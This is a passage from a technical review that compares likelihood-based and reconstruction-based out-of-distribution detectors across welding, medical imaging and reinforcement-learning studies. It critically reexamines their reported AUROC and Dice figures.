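| Vacuity | 0.34 (0.02) | 0.99 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.30 (0.03) | 1.05 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.28 (0.07) | 1.08 |
| ODIN | 0.25 (0.03) | 1.13 |
| Quantisation error | 0.20 (0.08) | 1.20 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.05 (0.14) | 1.43 |

Three of these scores use the classifier's output. Softmax confidence is the probability of the predicted class, ODIN is a modified version of that, and vacuity measures how little evidence the classifier's output provides for any class.

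Only autoregressive loss and vacuity exceed 0.33, both by a small margin. For every other score, the classifier did better on data that counted as OOD than on data that counted as familiar.

The paper doesn't state exactly which cycles count as ID and which as OOD, but each detector's own decisions probably determine the two groups. If the groups were simply the overlap joints and the T-joints, the measure would depend only on the classifier and every row would show the same number, but the rows differ. The thresholds also fit this reading, because the researchers chose each one on validation data from overlap joints, at the point that best separated the classifier's correct predictions from its wrong ones.

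On that reading, the measure shows whether a detector flags the cycles that the classifier gets wrong. This is useful in a factory, but it differs from recognising a new type of joint. Suppose a detector flags every T-joint cycle and no overlap cycle, which gives it an AUROC of 1. If the classifier has an F1 of 0.65 on overlap joints and 0.60 on T-joints, the combined measure is only 0.38. Even if the classifier were only guessing on T-joints, with an F1 of about 0.5, the measure would rise only to 0.49.

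The mix of good and bad welds also affects F1. Suppose the classifier recognises 70% of the good welds and 70% of the bad ones in both the accepted and flagged groups. If 60% of the accepted welds are good but only 30% of the flagged ones are, F1 averaged over the two classes is 0.694 for the accepted group and 0.674 for the flagged group. The combined measure is then 0.35, the same as the published result for autoregressive loss, although the classifier is no worse at recognising either kind of weld in the flagged group.

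Some differences between detectors are also small relative to the variation between training runs. If we treat the runs as independent, autoregressive loss leads vacuity by about a quarter of the standard error of the difference, reconstruction error by about 1.5 standard errors, and quantisation error by about three. Autoregressive loss therefore probably beats quantisation error and may beat reconstruction error, but its lead over vacuity is too small to distinguish from chance. The paper gives no AUROC for telling T-joints from overlap joints, so we don't know how the scores rank on that task.

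### Using the loss to decide when to retrain

The welding researchers also simulated a production line with 53 stages, each adding welding runs with new settings from both joint types. They compared never updating the classifier, updating it at every stage, and updating it only when the autoregressive loss exceeded the threshold. Updates mixed stored older data with the new data so the classifier would not forget what it had learned.

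The third policy made 17 updates, 67.9% fewer than updating at every stage. Its classifier did worse between stages 10 and 15, but from about stage 20 it performed roughly as well as the one updated at every stage. The classifier that was never updated got steadily worse.

This result is a better argument for the method than the combined measure is, because a factory would save labels in this way. But the experiment had no control that updated at 17 random or evenly spaced stages, so updating at every third stage, regardless of the loss, might have worked as well. The researchers also didn't try vacuity or reconstruction error as the trigger, so the result doesn't show that autoregressive loss is the best choice.

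### Head scans: likelihood against reconstruction error

*Transformer-based out-of-distribution detection for clinically safe segmentation* addresses false detections by networks that outline bleeding in head CT scans. Such a network will also find "bleeding" in a scan of another organ. The researchers tested three common measures of such a network's confidence, and with all three, confidence in these false detections overlapped with that in real ones.

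They then trained a latent transformer on 687 head CT scans and tested whether its likelihood could be used to keep unsuitable scans away from the network. The familiar test data were 47 head CTs from a separate source. The far-OOD data came from ten other combinations of organ and scan type, with up to 22 scans of each. For the near-OOD data, they made 705 scans by damaging each of the 47 head CTs in 15 ways.

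The token likelihood had an AUROC of 1.00 for all ten far-OOD classes. It also reached at least 0.96 for every kind of damage except left-right flips and the two weaker levels of noise. Reconstruction error from the same VQ-GAN did much worse. The errors for familiar and unfamiliar scans overlapped substantially, and some unfamiliar classes had much smaller errors than familiar scans.

A decoder makes only small errors on dark or mostly empty images, so Graham and colleagues divided each scan's error by the scan's mean intensity. This separated the far-OOD classes better but didn't help with damaged head scans. They report these results as plots without AUROCs, so readers can see that likelihood does best but not by how much.

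In the 2022 paper's experiments, only the final model never gave very unfamiliar inputs higher likelihoods than familiar ones, although the paper states this result without that qualification. Besides the reversals described earlier, MR scans of the brain's hippocampus had an AUROC of 0.00 in some of the other designs. The perfect scores therefore apply to one well-chosen design, not to latent transformers in general.

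Likelihood and the segmentation network's own confidence have partly opposite strengths. When the researchers darkened the scans, likelihood flagged all of them, but the confidence scores ranked false detections above real ones more often than not, with AUROCs of 0.33 to 0.36. On noisy scans, the confidence scores worked well, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.87, but likelihood missed the weaker noise. Although the AUROCs for confidence are measured on detected lesions and those for likelihood on whole scans, they support using likelihood as a first filter and confidence afterwards. A log-likelihood threshold of −7,000 would have removed most of the scans with many false detections.

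### Error after denoising

A year later, Graham, Pinaya and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised 3D out-of-distribution detection with latent diffusion models*, compared the latent transformer with a new kind of reconstruction error on the same test data. The method has five steps:

1. The VQ-GAN's encoder compresses the scan.
2. The method adds noise to the compressed scan at 50 different strengths.
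3. A diffusion model, trained on compressed head CT scans, removes the noise from each version.
4. The decoder turns each result back into a scan, and the method compares it with the original in two ways, by squared error and by the features that another network extracts.
5. Each of the 100 resulting errors is expressed in standard deviations from its average on familiar scans, and the average of all 100 is the OOD score.

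Using many noise strengths avoids having to pick one, which could be so weak that the model restores even an unfamiliar scan, or so strong that it can't restore a familiar one. Standardising the errors gives every strength a comparable influence. If familiar scans have an average error of 0.010 at one strength, with a standard deviation of 0.002, an error of 0.016 has a standardised value of 3.

The researchers trained a transformer and a diffusion model on the output of each VQ-GAN. The weaker compression gave the transformer 13,068 tokens per scan. The AUROCs are:

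| Unfamiliar scans | Likelihood, weaker compression | Denoising error, weaker compression | Likelihood, stronger compression | Denoising error, stronger compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR of head, hippocampus or prostate | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Head CT, skull removed | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Head CT, darkened to 10% or 1% | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Head CT, middle slices blank | 0.220 | 1.000 | 0.962 | 1.000 |
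| Head CT, top slices blank | 0.286 | 0.946 | 0.976 | 0.998 |
| Head CT, flipped front to back | 0.656 | 1.000 | 0.907 | 1.000 |
| Head CT, flipped left to right | 0.494 | 0.612 | 0.511 | 0.586 |

With weaker compression, likelihood completely reverses the ranking for six kinds of scan, while denoising error fails only on left-right flips and the faintest noise. With stronger compression, likelihood also works well, and the remaining gaps are small except for noise.

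Blanking out slices makes a scan simpler, so the low AUROCs for the blank slices fit the general pattern of high likelihood for simple inputs. The transformer's anomaly maps also fit this pattern. They often showed the blank region as normal, and in one example flagged only the edge where brain tissue stopped. The denoising model's maps marked the missing region correctly.

Denoising error can fail in the same way when compression is weak enough. At a third, still weaker level of compression, with about 100,000 positions per scan, only the diffusion model still fitted in memory. Its AUROC was 0.035 for hippocampus scans and 0.003 for scans darkened to 1%, both of which are mostly black. Graham and colleagues think the same amount of added noise hides less of the image at this resolution, so the model could restore these dark scans accurately at many noise levels. They plan to adjust the noise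 to the size of the input.

In these tests, denoising error worked across a wider range of compression levels than likelihood did, but not at every level. A suitable level is also easier to choose for denoising error, because the VQ-GAN only has to reconstruct familiar scans well, which a user can check without OOD data. Likelihood needs a representation that leaves out misleading detail, and Graham and colleagues consider how to train one an open question.

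### Why the noise results differ

The two head-scan studies used the same familiar scans and the same levels of added noise, but their latent transformers gave different results. All the AUROCs below are for stronger compression, and pixel values range from 0 to 1:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Likelihood, 2022 | Likelihood, 2023 | Denoising error, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.507 | 0.545 |
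| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.447 | 1.000 |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.456 | 1.000 |

With 47 scans in each group, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of roughly 0.06, so the differences in the first two rows could be due to chance, but the drop from 0.98 to 0.456 is far too large to be.

The later study changed several things at once. Its codebook had 1,024 entries instead of 256, and each entry had 64 dimensions instead of 256. The VQ-GAN had a different structure and different weights on its training losses. The transformer computed attention exactly instead of approximately, and it was trained on 614 scans because the researchers held out 69 for validation.

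The VQ-GAN is the most likely cause. In the 2022 study, changing only the VQ-GAN's training loss moved the AUROC for the strongest noise between 0.58 and 0.98. The 2023 encoder may have smoothed the noise away, leaving noisy and clean scans with almost the same tokens. Exact attention should, if anything, have helped. But neither study varied these factors one at a time from the 2023 settings, so this is a guess.

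The difference also makes denoising error's lead look larger, because it was compared with the weaker 2023 transformer. The 2022 transformer had detected front-to-back flips perfectly too, and at stronger compression, denoising error beat it by a large margin only on noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

### Small abnormalities in brain and abdominal scans

A tumour or lesion changes only part of a scan, so these studies also test whether a score can locate the abnormal region. *Anomaly detection through latent space restoration using vector-quantized variational autoencoders* reports results for slices with artificial anomalies. Its score is the sum of the token losses above 7, which correspond to probabilities below about 0.001. The AUROC was 0.97 for brain MR slices and 0.83 for abdominal CT slices, compared with 0.90 and 0.65 for the loss of an ordinary VAE.

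That comparison changes the model as well as the score, because the VAE compressed each slice to 128 numbers and had no codebook. The results also come from only four scans per body region, and the researchers chose the cut-off of 7 on those same scans. Stronger evidence comes from a public challenge with a secret test set, where the method placed second for whole-scan detection. Only methods that didn't use VAEs did better.

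An autoregressive transformer that reads an image's tokens row by row from the top left can't use anything below or to the right when it predicts a token. To address this, Pinaya, Tudosiu and colleagues trained eight transformers on the same tokens in eight different orders, obtained by mirroring and rotating the grid, and averaged their log-likelihoods (*Unsupervised Brain Anomaly Detection and Segmentation with Transformers*, 2021).

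In their first test, the familiar images were small head CT slices. The far-OOD images showed other body parts, and the near-OOD images were 100 head slices with computer-generated shapes pasted into them. The eight transformers had an AUROC of 1.000 on the far-OOD images and 0.921 on the near-OOD images. But a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar slices would still accept 41% of those with pasted shapes.

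Pinaya and colleagues also checked whether the VQ-VAE was responsible for the detection. They trained another VQ-VAE on images of all the body parts, so that it could encode each of them properly, but trained the transformers on head slices only. The AUROCs were 1.000 and 0.932, slightly better than before. The transformers can therefore recognise images unlike those they were trained on, even when the VQ-VAE was trained on that kind of image.

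The reconstruction error of a separate VAE had AUROCs of only 0.298 and 0.111, but these figures are doubtful. An AUROC of 0.111 would mean that pasting a foreign shape into a slice usually made it easier to reconstruct. It also contradicts the area of 0.672 under the precision–recall curve that the same table gives for the altered slices, where precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are OOD. With 1,000 familiar and 100 altered slices, an AUROC of 0.111 allows an area of at most about 0.16. Reversing the sign of the score would make the AUROC 0.889 and remove this contradiction, but some of the VAE's other figures would still not fit. The transformers' results look sound, but how far they beat reconstruction error in this test is uncertain.

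Their tests on locating anomalies give a cleaner comparison, because both methods use a VQ-VAE. The plain method marks the pixels that the VQ-VAE reconstructs badly. The transformer method finds tokens with a probability below 0.005, replaces them with more probable ones, and decodes the result into a "healed" image. It then marks the pixels where the original differs from the healed image, ignoring regions whose tokens were normal. The transformer method therefore uses likelihood to select regions and a reconstruction difference to outline the anomaly within them.

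The table gives Dice scores, which measure how well the marked pixels overlap with the true ones (1 is a perfect match):

| Abnormality | VQ-VAE reconstruction error | With eight transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes pasted into head CT slices | 0.457 | 0.895 |
| White matter lesions, UK Biobank | 0.028 | 0.232 |
| White matter lesions, second collection | 0.100 | 0.429 |
| Multiple sclerosis lesions | 0.040 | 0.378 |
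| Brain tumours | 0.331 | 0.759 |

Pinaya and colleagues chose the best threshold for each method on the test images, so these figures are upper limits, but the improvement is large in every row. For the pasted shapes, healing the image with a single transformer raised the score from 0.457 to 0.675, ignoring the regions with normal tokens raised it to 0.768, and using eight orders raised it to 0.895.

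### Masked prediction instead of a fixed order

A masked model hides some tokens and predicts them from all the visible ones, so it doesn't need an order. Naval Marimont, Siomos and Tarroni (2023), in *MIM-OOD*, compared this approach with an autoregressive transformer on brain tumours. They trained on scans of 1,013 healthy young adults and measured how well each model's token scores picked out the tokens that covered a tumour:

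| Model | AUROC for tumour tokens |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive transformer | 0.773 |
| Masked transformer | 0.827 |
| Transformer trained to spot replaced tokens | 0.859 |

The last model is a classifier. Naval Marimont and colleagues trained it to find patches of healthy scans where they had replaced the tokens with random ones. Training therefore requires no real tumours, but the model works only if tumours look enough like random tokens. Its precision, averaged over all levels of recall, was 0.186, so most of the tokens it flagged were false alarms. This figure is low partly because few tokens cover a tumour.

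They then used the classifier to find abnormal tokens and the masked transformer to replace them. The Dice score was 0.458, compared with 0.301 for the autoregressive transformer, and processing 32 images took 9.5 seconds instead of 244. The autoregressive method is slow because it processes tokens one at a time. It can also spread errors, because replacing one token changes the context for all later ones, so normal tokens may then look abnormal and be replaced too.

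These results measure how well the models locate tumours, and don't show which model would best separate scans with tumours from scans without them. The autoregressive transformer also used only one prediction order. Naval Marimont and colleagues cite a Dice score of 0.537 for the earlier ensemble with several orders, on the same collection of tumours but with a different type of MR image and about 14 times as many training scans. It is therefore unclear whether masked prediction would still score higher than such an ensemble if both were trained on the same data.

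### Trajectories, state-space models and discrete diffusion

*OOD-RL-Bench* compares eight detectors on data from LunarLander, a simple spacecraft simulation used in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. The data are trajectories, which record what the program observed and did at each step, with faults introduced such as altered sensor readings and changed physics. Several detectors accurately identified altered readings and sudden changes of regime, but delayed readings and faults in how the spacecraft responded to actions remained difficult to detect.

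The eight detectors include reconstruction error, Mahalanobis distance and a density estimate, but no likelihood from an autoregressive sequence model. The most similar one uses a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. It samples several predictions and uses the smallest error as the score. A likelihood score would instead sum the log-probabilities of the actual next states over the trajectory. The two scores can differ when the predictions are widely scattered, because one of them may happen to be close to the actual state.

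*OOD-RL-Bench* also compares scores after a fault with scores from normal flights at the same time step. The loss may rise or fall during a normal flight, for instance because landing is harder to predict than hovering. Without this comparison, a detector using any likelihood score for trajectories could seem to identify a fault merely because the fault began late in the flight.

None of the comparisons above include state-space or discrete diffusion models. A state-space language model processes text much like a recurrent network and gives an exact likelihood, so one can compute the same scores for it as for a transformer.

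A discrete diffusion model generates text by repeatedly filling in or correcting tokens, and usually gives only a lower bound on the log-likelihood. The bound can be looser for some texts than for others, so it can reverse the ranking even when the model's true likelihoods are in the right order. Suppose a familiar text has a true negative log-likelihood of 100 bits and an unfamiliar one 110. If the bound is loose by 25 bits for the first and 5 for the second, the computed values are 125 and 115, and the unfamiliar text looks more normal.

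The table sums up the direct comparisons. Figures are AUROCs unless it says otherwise:

| Study | Model family | Shift | Scores compared | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* | VQ-VAE and transformer | Overlap joints to T-joints | Autoregressive loss 0.35, vacuity 0.34, reconstruction 0.28, quantisation 0.20 (combined measure) | Unclear |
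| *Transformer-based out-of-distribution detection for clinically safe segmentation* | VQ-GAN and transformer | Head CT to other organs and damaged scans | Likelihood 1.00 on other organs; reconstruction error overlaps | Likelihood |
| Graham and colleagues | VQ-GAN with transformer or diffusion model | Same | Likelihood 0.00 to 1.00, depending on compression; denoising error mostly 1.00 | Denoising error |
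| *Anomaly detection through latent space restoration using vector-quantized variational autoencoders* | VQ-VAE and autoregressive network; separate VAE | Artificial anomalies in brain and abdomen | Unlikely tokens 0.97 and 0.83; VAE loss 0.90 and 0.65 | Unlikely tokens |
| Pinaya and colleagues | VQ-VAE and eight transformers; separate VAE | Head CT to other body parts and pasted shapes | Likelihood 1.000 and 0.921; VAE reconstruction 0.298 and 0.111 (doubtful) | Likelihood, by an uncertain margin |
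| Naval Marimont and colleagues | VQ-VAE with autoregressive or masked transformer | Healthy brains to tumours | Autoregressive 0.773, masked 0.827, trained classifier 0.859 (tokens) | Trained classifier |
| *OOD-RL-Bench* | Eight detectors, none a sequence likelihood | Faults in simulated flights | Reconstruction, density, prediction error and others | Depends on the fault |
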